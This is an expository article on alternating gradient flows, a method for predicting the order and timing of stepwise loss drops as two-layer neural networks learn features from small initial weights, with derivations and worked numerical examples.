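# Alternating gradient flows and the order in which two-layer neural networks learn features

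## Small initial weights and the stepwise fall of the loss

Alternating gradient flows (AGF) is a method for predicting the order in which a small neural network learns the parts of its task. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues proposed it in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) to explain a pattern that appears during training when the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, start very close to zero. The error stays almost flat for a long time, drops sharply, then stays flat again at a lower level, so a plot of error against time looks like a staircase. At each drop, the network learns one more component, or feature, of the target function.

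Such staircases also appear outside toy models. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, cite observations in residual networks trained without labels, in convolutional networks and in vision transformers. They add that the order matters in practice because training stops when the computing budget runs out, and the final model lacks whatever has not emerged by then.

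### The network and its training

A two-layer network with H hidden neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ σ(w₁ · x) + a₂ σ(w₂ · x) + … + a_H σ(w_H · x).

The input x is a list of numbers. Neuron i forms a weighted sum of them with its input weights wᵢ, passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation, and multiplies the result by its output weight aᵢ. The network is linear if σ(z) = z and quadratic if σ(z) = z². The ReLU activation, max(0, z), replaces negative values with zero. In all three cases σ(0) = 0, so a neuron whose weights are zero contributes nothing to the output.

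Let y(x) be the target, the value the network ought to produce. The residual is what remains to be learned, r(x) = y(x) − f(x), and the squared loss is half the average of r(x)² over the inputs. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every weight a small step in the direction of steepest descent. In the limit of infinitely small steps it becomes gradient flow, a differential equation for the weights:

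daᵢ/dt = E[ r(x) σ(wᵢ · x) ],  dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ E[ r(x) σ′(wᵢ · x) x ],

where E stands for the average over inputs. The neurons influence one another only through the residual.

Both right-hand sides vanish when all the weights are zero, so the gradient is zero there. This point is usually a saddle, meaning that the loss still falls in some direction. Near a saddle the weights change slowly and the loss hardly changes, which produces a plateau in training. A large network has many other saddles. If neurons with zero weights are added to a narrower network that has already reached its own best fit, the gradient is still zero, although the wider network could do better. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove a general version of this embedding of narrower networks in wider ones, which also covers convolutional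 and attention layers.

Training starts closer to the saddle at zero when the initialization scale α, the typical size of the initial weights, is smaller. The theory of the staircase concerns the limit as α goes to zero.

### One neuron

The smallest network with a plateau has one linear neuron and one input, f(x) = a w x. Let x have mean zero and unit variance, and let the target be y = βx with β > 0. The loss is then ½(β − aw)², and gradient flow reads

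da/dt = w(β − aw),  dw/dt = a(β − aw).

Both a² and w² change at the same rate, 2aw(β − aw), so their difference never changes. A neuron that starts at a = w = α keeps its two weights equal, and a single equation for the product u = aw describes everything:

du/dt = 2u(β − u),  u(0) = α².

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation in the course of analysing much larger linear networks. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

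u(t) = β exp(2βt) / (exp(2βt) − 1 + β/α²).

While u is much smaller than β, the factor β − u is close to β, so u grows exponentially, with u(t) ≈ α² exp(2βt). The loss barely changes until u becomes comparable to β. Setting α² exp(2βt) equal to β and solving for t gives a wait of about log(1/α)/β + log(β)/(2β), where the second term does not depend on α.

The duration of the drop does not depend on α. The product climbs from 10 to 90 percent of its final value in about 2.2/β. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau but not the drop, which makes the drop look sharper on the scale of the whole run. With β = 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the loss stays within one percent of its starting value until t ≈ 11.2, and by t ≈ 14.9 it has fallen by 99 percent.

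The plateau occurs because the model multiplies two weights. A one-layer model f(x) = bx obeys db/dt = β − b and learns fastest at the start. In the two-layer version, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, both change slowly. The origin is a saddle because the loss falls away from it along the line a = w and rises along the line a = −w. A neuron that starts exactly on the second line moves into the origin and stays there, but from any other nonzero start it escapes.

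Two such neurons are enough to make the loss fall in steps. Suppose the target depends on two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, with strengths 2 and 1, and each neuron receives only one of them. The products then grow independently. With α again set to one millionth, the loss starts at 2.5, drops to 0.5 at about t = 7, and drops to zero at about t = 14. The strengths alone determine the order and size of the drops, and the strengths and α together determine their timing.

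### Large initial weights

With large initial weights, the loss no longer falls in steps. The same example shows this if we pair the neuron with a second one of opposite sign, so that the output starts at zero at any scale: f(x) = (a₁w₁ − a₂w₂)x, with all four weights initially equal to α. For small α, the first neuron grows after the usual delay while the second shrinks. For large α, the output changes at a rate of roughly 4α²(β − f), so the error decays exponentially from the start, and the weights barely move. With α = 10 and β = 1, each weight needs to change by only about 0.025, or 0.25%, to fit the target.

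*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this behaviour lazy training. The loss falls a long way before the derivative of the output with respect to the weights changes noticeably, so the model acts like its linear approximation around the initial weights. In a lazy two-layer network, the hidden neurons keep roughly their random initial directions, and training only adjusts how they are combined. Chizat and colleagues fitted a two-layer ReLU network to data from a network with three neurons. The hidden neurons moved to the three true directions when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the network also reached almost zero training loss, but the neurons barely moved, and in 100 dimensions the error on new data grew with the size of the initial weights. Convolutional networks for image recognition also performed worse in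 the lazy regime.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric account, based on how far a linear network's random starting point lies from the nearest saddle and the nearest global minimum as the width grows. When the variance of the initial weights shrinks more slowly than one over the width, the network starts very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. When the variance shrinks faster than that, the network starts very close to a saddle and far from every global minimum. The border between these cases is the mean-field regime, in which plateaus can still appear but do not lengthen as the network widens. The paper also tested networks on reconstructing a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from a fifth of its entries. Lazy networks, which start near a minimum, returned matrices of almost full rank, and their errors on the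 hidden entries were about as large as those from an answer of all zeros, or larger. For networks that started near the saddle, the error approached zero.

Papers on the subject often call training that moves from saddle to saddle "rich" and its opposite "lazy", as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) does. In the rich regime, training takes longer the smaller the initial weights are, and it can also fail. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) constructs a simple data set on which a ReLU network with small initial weights never reaches zero loss, even with unlimited neurons and time.

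### From singular modes to ReLU networks

Researchers knew about plateaus long before deep learning. Rawal and DeWeese trace work on them to 1995, when Biehl and Schwarze, and also Saad and Solla, used methods from statistical physics to study networks whose hidden neurons take a long time to specialize. In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari connected plateaus with redundant hidden neurons. These analyses did not give a formula for a whole sequence of steps.

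Saxe and colleagues supplied one for linear networks. The correlations between inputs and outputs form a matrix, which the singular value decomposition splits into modes. Each mode pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength s, its singular value. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the initial weights already line up with the modes, every mode follows the one-neuron equation with s in place of β. The network therefore learns stronger modes first, and the wait for each mode is inversely proportional to its strength. Because the alignment assumption is strong, Saxe and colleagues checked it by simulation, using 32 input patterns whose properties came from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the formula closely. A network with the S-shaped tanh activation did too, though they warned that this agreement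 probably depended on the task.

Jacot and colleagues removed the alignment assumption. They proved that as α goes to zero, gradient flow leaves the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if it had a single neuron in each hidden layer, and that this path leads to a saddle of rank one. For networks of more than three layers, the proof guarantees this only with probability at least one half. They conjectured that the flow then repeats this process, adding one rank at a time until it reaches a minimum. In a simulation with a target of rank three, the loss curve had three plateaus. The proof stops after the first step because nobody could rule out that the flow approaches the second saddle from a direction that prevents it from leaving in the expected way. The time spent near the origin is of order log(1/α) for two layers, as in the one-neuron example, but grows like a power of 1/α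 for deeper networks. Rawal and DeWeese have since found the same difference in scaling in nonlinear networks with smooth activations, where it depends on how many layers start small.

The later steps are now better established for two-layer linear networks. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) give the full sequence for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, with one layer starting at zero and the other at a small random matrix. A mode of strength s appears at time log(1/ρ)/(2s), where ρ is proportional to the square of the weight scale, so the formula agrees with log(1/α)/β. They also show that the directions of the weights settle early in the plateau, within a time that does not depend on α, while the loss is still at its starting value. Distinct steps require gaps between the strengths. In very large networks with a continuous range of singular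 values, the loss falls smoothly, although the strongest modes still appear first.

ReLU networks have no such matrix of modes, but Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, found a comparable regularity in them. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to pass through five points on a zigzag. A network of that size can fit the points in infinitely many ways, and with large initial weights the result was an elaborate curve. As they scaled the same initial weights down, the curve turned into straight segments from point to point. The output of a ReLU network with one input is a line with kinks, one for each neuron. During training, the kinks first moved and gathered in a few places while the loss stayed roughly constant, and the loss fell only afterwards.

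A ReLU neuron responds only to data points on one side of a boundary, so each direction of its weights selects one of finitely many subsets of the data. While all weights are tiny, the residual is simply the target, and each neuron turns towards one of a few directions determined by the data, however many neurons there are. Maennel and colleagues also noted that the neurons grow at different exponential rates, so those with the strongest pull from the data become relevant first. Their argument works in the limit of infinitely small weights. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) objected in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that it gives no error bound for weights of finite size and no limit on how long the turning takes, though the phase in which the turning can happen lasts only a time of order log(1/α). Min and colleagues, and Boursier and Flammarion,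 later closed these gaps under assumptions on the data.

In a linear network with uncorrelated inputs, one can read the whole sequence of steps from a matrix before training begins. This does not work with a nonlinear activation, because the data a ReLU neuron responds to change as the neuron turns, and every drop in the loss changes the residual that guides the neurons still close to zero. A drop may not even correspond to a single component of the target. Rawal and DeWeese show that, in networks with smooth activations and a single output, several nonlinear components of the target can leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. To study whether one can still predict the order, timing and size of the steps in a nonlinear network, AGF tracks the neurons that are still close to zero and how well each one's output matches the residual, which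 Kunin and colleagues call its utility.

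## Dormant neurons, their utility and the race to activate

Neuron i has input weights wᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, which together make up θᵢ. It contributes fᵢ(x; θᵢ) = aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) to the output, and its norm ‖θᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. All the norms start near α. On each later plateau, AGF sorts the neurons into a dormant set and an active set. Dormant neurons still have norms close to zero and barely affect the output. Active neurons have norms of order one and together produce almost the whole output.

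### Plateaus with some neurons near zero

Suppose the active neurons, taken as a small network of their own, have reached a critical point, where the gradient of their loss is zero. Now add the dormant neurons with all their weights set to exactly zero. Since σ(0) = 0, they contribute nothing to the output, so the residual stays as it was and the active neurons remain at rest. For each dormant neuron, gradient flow gives

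da/dt = E[ r(x) σ(0) ] = 0,  dw/dt = a E[ r(x) σ′(0) x ] = 0,

where dw/dt vanishes because a = 0. Nothing moves, so the critical point of the small network is also a critical point of the large one. There are 2^H ways to divide H neurons into dormant and active ones, and Kunin and colleagues use these divisions to organize the critical points of the loss. The origin is the critical point at which every neuron is dormant.

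A small network can be placed inside a large one by adding zero weights, or by copying a neuron's input weights and splitting its output weight between the copies, which leaves the output unchanged. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses such steps to prove that every critical point of a narrower network reappears in any wider one, whatever the data, loss or activation. AGF uses only the critical points that come from zero weights, because a network with small initial weights starts near them.

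A dormant neuron in AGF is small but still learning. Only a neuron at exactly zero never moves, as Kunin (2025) notes in slides on the method, and random initial weights are not exactly zero. The term means something different in reinforcement learning. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a neuron dormant if its average activation is at most a small fraction of the average in its layer. They found that such neurons accumulate while an agent learns to play Atari games and then mostly stay inactive, and that removing them did not change the agent's performance. Removing AGF's dormant neurons would also leave the current loss almost unchanged, but it would prevent every later drop in the loss.

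### Utility

To see how training leaves a plateau, give the dormant neurons small non-zero weights and let g(x) be the sum of their outputs. If r(x) is the residual that the active neurons alone leave, the loss of the whole network is

½ E[ (r − g)² ] = ½ E[ r² ] − E[ r g ] + ½ E[ g² ].

The term ½ E[r²] is the loss on the plateau. The term E[r g] is a sum with one part for each dormant neuron, and that part is the neuron's utility:

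U(θᵢ) = E[ fᵢ(x; θᵢ) · r(x) ].

The utility is positive if the neuron's output and the remaining error tend to have the same sign, and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. A dormant neuron with positive utility lowers the loss by growing, and one with negative utility lowers it by shrinking or turning. Kumar and Haupt (2024) studied the same quantity in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, where they called it the "neural correlation function" and summed over the training examples instead of averaging.

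The remaining term, ½ E[g²], is the only one that contains products of different dormant neurons' outputs. In linear, ReLU and quadratic networks, a neuron's output and its utility both scale with the same power of its norm, so ½ E[g²] scales with twice that power. If the power is 2 and the norms are 0.0001, the utility is of order 10⁻⁸ and the products are of order 10⁻¹⁶. Each dormant neuron therefore moves almost exactly as it would without the others. They all respond to the same residual, which hardly changes because the active neurons are at rest.

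Dormant neurons do not influence one another, so they can all turn towards the same direction. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two neurons that start from small weights. Both first turn towards the bisector of the directions in the target, then grow along it until they are near a saddle. They separate only when they leave that saddle.

### How a dormant neuron turns and grows

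How fast a dormant neuron activates depends on the leading order κ of its utility, the degree of the first non-zero term when we expand the utility in the neuron's weights around zero. A linear neuron computes a(w · x), which contains the output weight a and the input weights w once each, so κ = 2. A ReLU neuron also has κ = 2, because doubling all its weights multiplies its output by four. A quadratic neuron computes a(w · x)², which contains the input weights twice, so κ = 3. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) consider larger values in *Sequential Group Composition*. Their networks learn to combine a sequence of k items, for instance to add k numbers modulo p, and use an activation of degree k, so κ = k + 1.

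The target also affects κ. The tanh activation is close to z − z³/3 for small z, so a tanh neuron has κ = 2 if the residual correlates with at least one input. If the residual correlates with none, the terms of degree 2 average to zero and κ is at least 4. But the neuron's output still has degree 2, so the products of dormant outputs in ½ E[g²] also have degree 4, and we can no longer safely treat the neurons as independent. Rawal and DeWeese's theorem on smooth activations excludes this case by assuming a non-zero correlation between the target and the inputs.

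If the utility has leading order κ, multiplying a neuron's weights by a small constant c multiplies its utility by c^κ:

U(cθ) = c^κ U(θ).

Differentiating U(cθ) = c^κ U(θ) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity, θ · ∇U(θ) = κ U(θ). Differentiating it with respect to θ shows that the gradient scales with one less power of c, ∇U(cθ) = c^(κ−1) ∇U(θ).

Without the tiny interaction terms, gradient flow for a dormant neuron is simply dθ/dt = ∇U(θ). Write θ̄ = θ/‖θ‖ for the direction, a vector of norm one. The norm changes at a rate equal to the component of the gradient along θ̄, and the two identities turn this into

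d‖θ‖/dt = θ̄ · ∇U(θ) = κ ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U(θ̄).

The direction changes because of the rest of the gradient, the part perpendicular to θ̄. A sideways push turns a short vector further than a long one, which accounts for a division by the norm:

dθ̄/dt = ‖θ‖^(κ−2) P ∇U(θ̄),

where P removes the component along θ̄. The direction thus climbs towards higher utility on the sphere of unit vectors. Meanwhile the norm grows at a rate set by the utility of the current direction, and shrinks if that utility is negative.

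Since ‖θ‖ is tiny, the factor ‖θ‖^(κ−2) in the direction equation is far larger than the factor ‖θ‖^(κ−1) in the norm equation. A neuron can therefore turn a long way before its norm changes noticeably in absolute terms, and Kunin and colleagues rely on this when they treat the residual as constant. Relative growth, however, scales with the same power of ‖θ‖ as turning, since dividing the norm equation by ‖θ‖ gives ‖θ‖^(κ−2). For κ = 2, the turning still finishes early because the norm has to grow by a factor of about 1/α, while the direction only turns through a fixed angle. For larger κ, a neuron may still be turning when it activates.

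The linear neuron f(x) = a w x with target βx shows both motions. Set a = ‖θ‖ cos φ and w = ‖θ‖ sin φ, and let the input have mean zero and unit variance. The utility at unit norm is then (β/2) sin 2φ, and the equations become

dφ/dt = β cos 2φ,  d log‖θ‖/dt = β sin 2φ.

The best direction is φ = 45°, where a = w and the utility is β/2, and the worst is φ = −45°, where a = −w. With β = 1 and an initial norm of 0.0001, a neuron that starts in the best direction reaches a norm of one at t ≈ 9.2. If the neuron instead starts at −40°, close to the worst direction, its norm first falls to about 42 percent of its initial value, at t ≈ 1.2, while the neuron turns. The norm then grows and reaches one at t ≈ 11.7.

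Kumar and Haupt prove that this kind of turning occurs in any network whose output has degree 2 in its weights, including two-layer ReLU networks. They scale a fixed starting point towards zero and look at the network after a time that does not depend on the scale. Every neuron is still small, and each either points almost exactly in a direction where the utility on the unit sphere is stationary and not negative, or has shrunk to a small fraction of its starting size. A stationary direction need not maximize the utility, so neurons can settle on different directions with different utilities. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) uses the same correlation function for networks with outputs of degree above 2.

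In one of Kumar and Haupt's experiments, 20 neurons with a squared ReLU activation learned a function of two inputs from 50 examples, starting from weights of about 0.00001. The neurons' angles settled at the predicted values while the loss barely changed. For ReLU networks, the proof also assumes that gradient flow has only one solution from the starting point. It needs this assumption because gradient flow can have several solutions at a kink, some of which stay there for an arbitrarily long time before moving on. Kumar and Haupt show that almost all starting points satisfy the assumption for one simple function of two variables. They leave open whether the same holds for ReLU networks, which they consider difficult to prove.

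### The activation time

To find how long a neuron stays dormant, collect its utility over time. The accumulated utility is

S(t) = ∫ κ U(θ̄(s)) ds, from s = 0 to s = t.

For κ = 2, the norm equation is d log‖θ‖/dt = 2U(θ̄), so growth is exponential in S:

‖θ(t)‖ = ‖θ(0)‖ exp(S(t)).

For κ above 2, we divide the norm equation by ‖θ‖^(κ−1) and integrate, which gives

‖θ(t)‖^(2−κ) = ‖θ(0)‖^(2−κ) − (κ − 2) S(t).

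AGF counts a neuron as active once its norm reaches one, since from then on it affects the residual. Setting ‖θ(t)‖ = 1 shows how much utility the neuron has to accumulate first:

- for κ = 2, S = −log‖θ(0)‖;
- for κ above 2, S = (‖θ(0)‖^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2).

Each dormant neuron accumulates utility at its own rate and has its own threshold. The plateau ends when the first neuron reaches its threshold. Because the threshold applies to utility accumulated over the neuron's whole history, a neuron that aligns with a good direction early can activate before one that aligns with an excellent direction late.

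If a neuron points in its final direction from the start, S grows at the constant rate κU, so the wait is the threshold divided by κU. Replacing U with the highest possible utility gives a lower bound on the wait for any neuron. Kunin and colleagues use this bound in tasks where they cannot compute the integral.

Take a utility of 0.5, an initial norm of 0.0001 and perfect alignment. The threshold for κ = 2 is −log(0.0001) ≈ 9.21, and S grows at rate 1, so the wait is about 9.2. For κ = 3 the threshold is 10,000 − 1 = 9,999 and S grows at rate 1.5, so the wait is about 6,666. The growth also follows a different course:

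| Norm reached | Time for κ = 2 | Time for κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.7 | 3,333 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6,600 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 6,660 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 6,666 |

With κ = 2, the norm grows by a factor of ten every 2.3 units of time. With κ = 3, the norm only doubles in the first half of the wait and grows by its last factor of ten in the final thousandth. AGF's choice of one as the threshold therefore matters little. Lowering it to one half shortens the wait by about 8 percent for κ = 2 and by about 0.01 percent for κ = 3.

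The initial norm matters far more. For κ = 2, halving it to 0.00005 adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the threshold and lengthens the wait by about 8 percent, to 9.9. For κ = 3, halving it roughly doubles both the threshold and the wait, which rises to about 13,333.

This can change which neuron activates first. Suppose neuron A has utility 0.5 and initial norm 0.0001, while neuron B has utility 0.4 and initial norm 0.0002. For κ = 2, A activates first, at time 9.2, and B activates at 10.6. B would need an initial norm more than six times A's to activate as early as A. For κ = 3, B activates first, at about 4,166, and A activates at 6,666.

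These formulas are approximations that hold the residual constant and keep only the leading term of the utility. Rawal and DeWeese's scaling law for networks with smooth activations has the same form and holds for the whole gradient flow. They derive it first for a chain of single weights. If r of the weights start at a small value ε, each grows at a rate proportional to its own value to the power r − 1. This is the same equation as for the norm of an aligned neuron, with r in place of κ. The resulting wait is proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2 and to ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. They prove that full networks follow the same scaling, but the theorem does not determine the constant in front. In simulations with r from 1 to 6, they fitted that constant at a single initialization scale for each r, so the simulations tested how the wait depends on the initial scale but not its absolute length. The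 formula closely predicted the escape times at the other scales.

### Rescaled time

Both thresholds grow without limit as α goes to zero, like log(1/α) for κ = 2 and like α^(2−κ) for κ > 2, so in ordinary time a network in the limit would never leave the origin. Kunin and colleagues therefore speed up time by multiplying all gradients by a learning rate η, which changes the weights' speed but not their path. They set η to the average threshold over random initial weights. In the new time, a typical neuron activates when S, the time integral of κU, reaches about one.

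For κ = 2, this makes the thresholds of all the neurons equal in the limit of small α. Initial norms of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ give thresholds of 9.2 and 8.5, about 8 percent apart. With norms of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, the thresholds are 92.1 and 91.4, less than 1 percent apart. For κ = 3, a neuron with half the norm of another has twice its threshold at every scale, so random differences in initial size still affect the thresholds in the limit.

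The drops also become steeper in rescaled time. For κ = 2, a smaller α lengthens only the plateau, so the drop's rescaled duration goes to zero as α does. Kunin and colleagues expect the limiting path to jump from one saddle to the next, resting at each. They cite a theorem by Bakhtin that establishes such behaviour for smooth systems that start at a critical point and receive vanishingly small random disturbances. Nobody has proved it for gradient flow in two-layer networks in general.

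Marchetti and colleagues rescale time differently, giving each neuron its own learning rate of log(1/α) times the neuron's norm to the power 1 − k, or equivalently 2 − κ. This exactly cancels the slowdown at small norms, so every neuron grows exponentially, as it would with κ = 2. Unlike a learning rate shared by all neurons, it also changes the outcome of the race. For κ = 3, neuron B above beats neuron A under ordinary gradient flow, but A wins with norm-dependent learning rates. An order derived with these rates therefore need not hold for ordinary training, unless the neurons start with nearly equal norms or their utilities differ enough to outweigh the difference in norms.

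### Utility and the size of the loss drop

Utility at unit norm measures how fast a neuron grows, but not how much the loss falls by the time it stops growing, because a large neuron also changes the residual it responds to. Once the neuron is large, the term ½ E[g²], which is negligible on the plateau, matters as much as the utility.

A short calculation separates the two. Let a single neuron with fixed direction θ̄ grow while the other active neurons stay put, and suppose that its output scales with the power κ of its norm. At norm R it lowers the loss by

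R^κ U(θ̄) − ½ R^(2κ) E[ f(x; θ̄)² ].

This is largest when R^κ = U(θ̄)/E[f(x; θ̄)²], and the loss has then fallen by

U(θ̄)² / (2 E[ f(x; θ̄)² ]).

The fall therefore depends on both the neuron's utility and its average squared output. A neuron with a large output at unit norm needs to grow only a little, so it stops growing early.

A network can learn a feature that lowers the loss less before one that lowers it more. Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs, each with its own linear neuron. The first input has variance 4 and enters the target with coefficient 1. The second has variance 1 and coefficient 3. An aligned neuron on an input of variance v and coefficient β has utility βv/2, and it lowers the loss by β²v/2 when it is fully grown. The utilities are therefore 2 and 1.5, while the loss reductions are 2 and 4.5. With initial norms of 0.0001, the neuron on the first input activates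 at t ≈ 2.3 and the other at t ≈ 3.1. The first neuron activates earlier because its input varies more, which produces a stronger gradient while the weights are small.

If all inputs have the same variance, ranking by utility gives the same order as ranking by loss drop. In the two-input example with strengths 2 and 1 and unit variances, the utilities are 1 and 0.5, and the loss drops are 2 and 0.5.

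### What carries over to the next plateau

When one neuron activates, AGF records the norm and direction of every neuron that is still dormant and uses them as the starting point for the next plateau, rather than resetting those neurons to their initial weights. The dormant neurons have been growing all along, although their growth is not visible in the loss.

In the example with strengths 2 and 1 and initial weights of one millionth, the loss dropped at about t = 7 and t = 14. By the time the stronger neuron activated, the weaker neuron's norm was already halfway to one on a logarithmic scale. If the weaker neuron had begun to grow only after the first drop, the second drop would have come at about t = 21.

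For fully connected linear networks, Kunin and colleagues apply the same analysis to orthogonal directions instead of single neurons. Mixing the hidden neurons and undoing the mixture in the output layer leaves the network's function unchanged, so a single neuron has no separate role. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, a mode of strength s activates at rescaled time 1/s. For modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the loss drops at times 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If modes did not keep their growth from earlier plateaus, the drops would come at 0.25, 0.75 and 1.75. The times that Martin and colleagues prove for random initial weights follow the same pattern.

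Accumulated utility also carries over when κ = 3, but a neuron's norm is a poor guide to how much it has accumulated. Suppose two aligned neurons start with norm 0.0001 and have utilities 0.5 and 0.4. When the stronger one activates at t ≈ 6,666, the weaker one has accumulated 80 percent of the utility it needs to activate, but its norm has only risen to 0.0005. If its utility stays the same, it activates after another 1,667 units of time. Kunin and colleagues account for this carryover in their bounds for quadratic networks and linear attention, where the minimum time left before the next activation is inversely proportional to the largest norm among the dormant neurons.

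In these examples the waiting neuron's utility stays the same after the drop. If the utility instead changes sign, the neuron's earlier growth delays its activation. Kunin and colleagues analyze this case for diagonal linear networks, in which each neuron receives a single input and the inputs may be correlated. In rescaled time, and in the limit of small α, each dormant neuron has a running total that starts at zero and changes at a rate equal to the correlation between its input and the residual. The neuron activates with a positive coefficient if the total reaches 1 and with a negative coefficient if it reaches −1.

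Suppose a neuron's running total has reached 0.6 when another neuron activates. If the correlation is then 0.5, the total needs another 0.4 for the neuron to activate, which takes 0.8. If the change in the residual has turned the correlation to −0.5, the total has to go from 0.6 down to −1, which takes 3.2. A neuron starting from zero would take 2. As the total falls, the neuron shrinks back to its initial norm, its output changes sign, and it grows again. Accumulated utility is the absolute value of the running total, so it falls to zero before it rises again.

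A drop can also change the direction in which utility is highest. In a fully connected linear network with correlated inputs, the modes of the new residual may not align with those of the old one, so the dormant directions have to turn before their growth contributes to the new modes. Kunin and colleagues derive a formula for the activation times by assuming that this turning preserves the ranking of the dormant directions. The formula matched their simulations, but they leave it as a conjecture.

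Kumar and Haupt prove part of what such an argument needs. Near a saddle where some neurons have settled and the rest are close to zero, the small neurons either turn towards stationary directions of the utility for the new residual, as they did near the origin, or shrink further towards zero. The theorem assumes that the network starts near such a saddle. It does not show that training from small weights reaches one, and it does not track the dormant neurons' norms carried over from the previous plateau.

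## Active neurons and the full alternating procedure

A plateau ends when the first dormant neuron reaches a norm of one. That neuron then starts to change the residual, which affects every active neuron. In the second half of each round, which Kunin and colleagues call cost minimization, AGF therefore moves all the active neurons together by gradient flow on the loss until they stop changing. The previously active neurons start from their final weights in the previous round, and the new one starts in the direction it had when it activated.

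AGF keeps the dormant neurons fixed during this step. For κ = 2, a drop takes roughly the same ordinary time at every α, so a dormant neuron's norm changes during the drop by a factor that does not depend on α. The neuron must grow by a factor of about 1/α in total, so the growth that AGF ignores becomes negligible as α goes to zero.

When the active neurons are at rest, the gradient of the loss with respect to each of their output weights is zero:

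E[ r(x) σ(wᵢ · x) ] = 0.

Multiplying by aᵢ shows that every active neuron now has zero utility. In linear, ReLU and quadratic networks, a dormant neuron whose input weights point the same way as an active neuron's computes a multiple of the same function. Its utility is therefore zero too, however high it was before the drop. The utilities of the other dormant neurons also change, because the residual has changed.

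The same condition determines the loss at the new plateau. The output f is a weighted sum of functions that are uncorrelated with the residual r, so E[r f] = 0 and the loss equals ½ E[y²] − ½ E[f²].

### The algorithm

With both halves of a round in place, AGF runs as follows.

1. Draw small random initial weights. Mark every neuron as dormant, set its accumulated utility to zero, and set the residual equal to the target.
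2. Hold the residual fixed. Let each dormant neuron turn towards higher utility on the unit sphere, and add up κ times its utility over time.
3. Stop when the first dormant neuron reaches its threshold. Record the time, along with the norms and directions of the neurons that are still dormant.
4. Move the neuron that reached its threshold to the active set, and run gradient flow on the loss of the active neurons alone until they come to rest.
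5. Return any active neuron that has shrunk to almost zero to the dormant set.
6. Record the loss and compute the new residual, which gives every dormant neuron a new utility.
7. Stop if no dormant neurons remain or if the network is at a local minimum of the loss. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The recorded times and losses form a staircase curve, which can be compared with a real training run from the same initial weights. Steps 2 and 4 both use local search, so a neuron may converge to a direction that is not the best one, and the active neurons may converge to a loss above the lowest they could reach.

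The two parts of the stopping rule correspond to two ways learning can end. First, the network can run out of dormant neurons. For example, Martin and colleagues prove that a linear network with m hidden neurons, trained on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, learns only the m strongest modes. Second, the network can reach a local minimum while some neurons are still dormant, and these then stay dormant.

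Activating one neuron per round is a simplification, because several neurons may turn towards the same direction and reach their thresholds at almost the same time. In their analysis of quadratic networks, Kunin and colleagues let a group of neurons activate at once.

### How an active neuron becomes dormant again

Step 5 is possible because of a quantity that gradient flow conserves. Suppose that σ scales with the power κ − 1 of its input, as it does in linear and ReLU networks (κ = 2) and in quadratic networks (κ = 3). Then σ′(z) z = (κ − 1) σ(z), and the gradient flow equations give

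d(aᵢ²)/dt = 2 E[ r fᵢ ],  d‖wᵢ‖²/dt = 2(κ − 1) E[ r fᵢ ].

The right-hand sides differ only by the factor κ − 1, so the difference

c = (κ − 1) aᵢ² − ‖wᵢ‖²

never changes, on plateaus or during drops. Kunin and colleagues use it to bound the norm of a neuron from below: ‖θᵢ‖² can never be smaller than −c or than c/(κ − 1).

Whether a neuron can return to dormancy therefore depends on its initial weights. When κ = 2, a neuron that starts with a = 1 and w = 2 has c = −3, so its norm can never fall below √3 ≈ 1.73. If it starts with a = 0.0001 and w = 0.0002, the bound is about 0.00017, and its norm can shrink almost to zero after the neuron has been active.

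When a neuron's output weight a is zero, the conserved difference c = a² − ‖w‖² gives ‖w‖² = −c, which is of order α². A neuron with small initial weights must therefore shrink to this size before its output weight can change sign. If c is positive, a can never reach zero and keeps its sign throughout training. In either case, the active neurons cannot lower the loss by flipping the sign of one output weight while that neuron stays large.

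### Diagonal linear networks

Diagonal linear networks are a good test of AGF because researchers had already worked out the limit of gradient flow for them. In these networks, the product of a neuron's two weights is the coefficient of its single input. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) gave an algorithm for the sequence of saddles and the times of the jumps between them.

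The algorithm uses the running totals from the previous section, and a neuron activates when its total reaches 1 or −1. After each activation, the coefficients jump to the values that minimize the loss under two constraints. A coefficient whose total lies strictly between −1 and 1 must be zero, and one whose total has reached 1 or −1 must be zero or have the same sign as the total.

In AGF, the sign constraint comes from the conserved difference. A coefficient cannot change sign during a drop without passing through zero, where the neuron becomes dormant and has to accumulate utility again.

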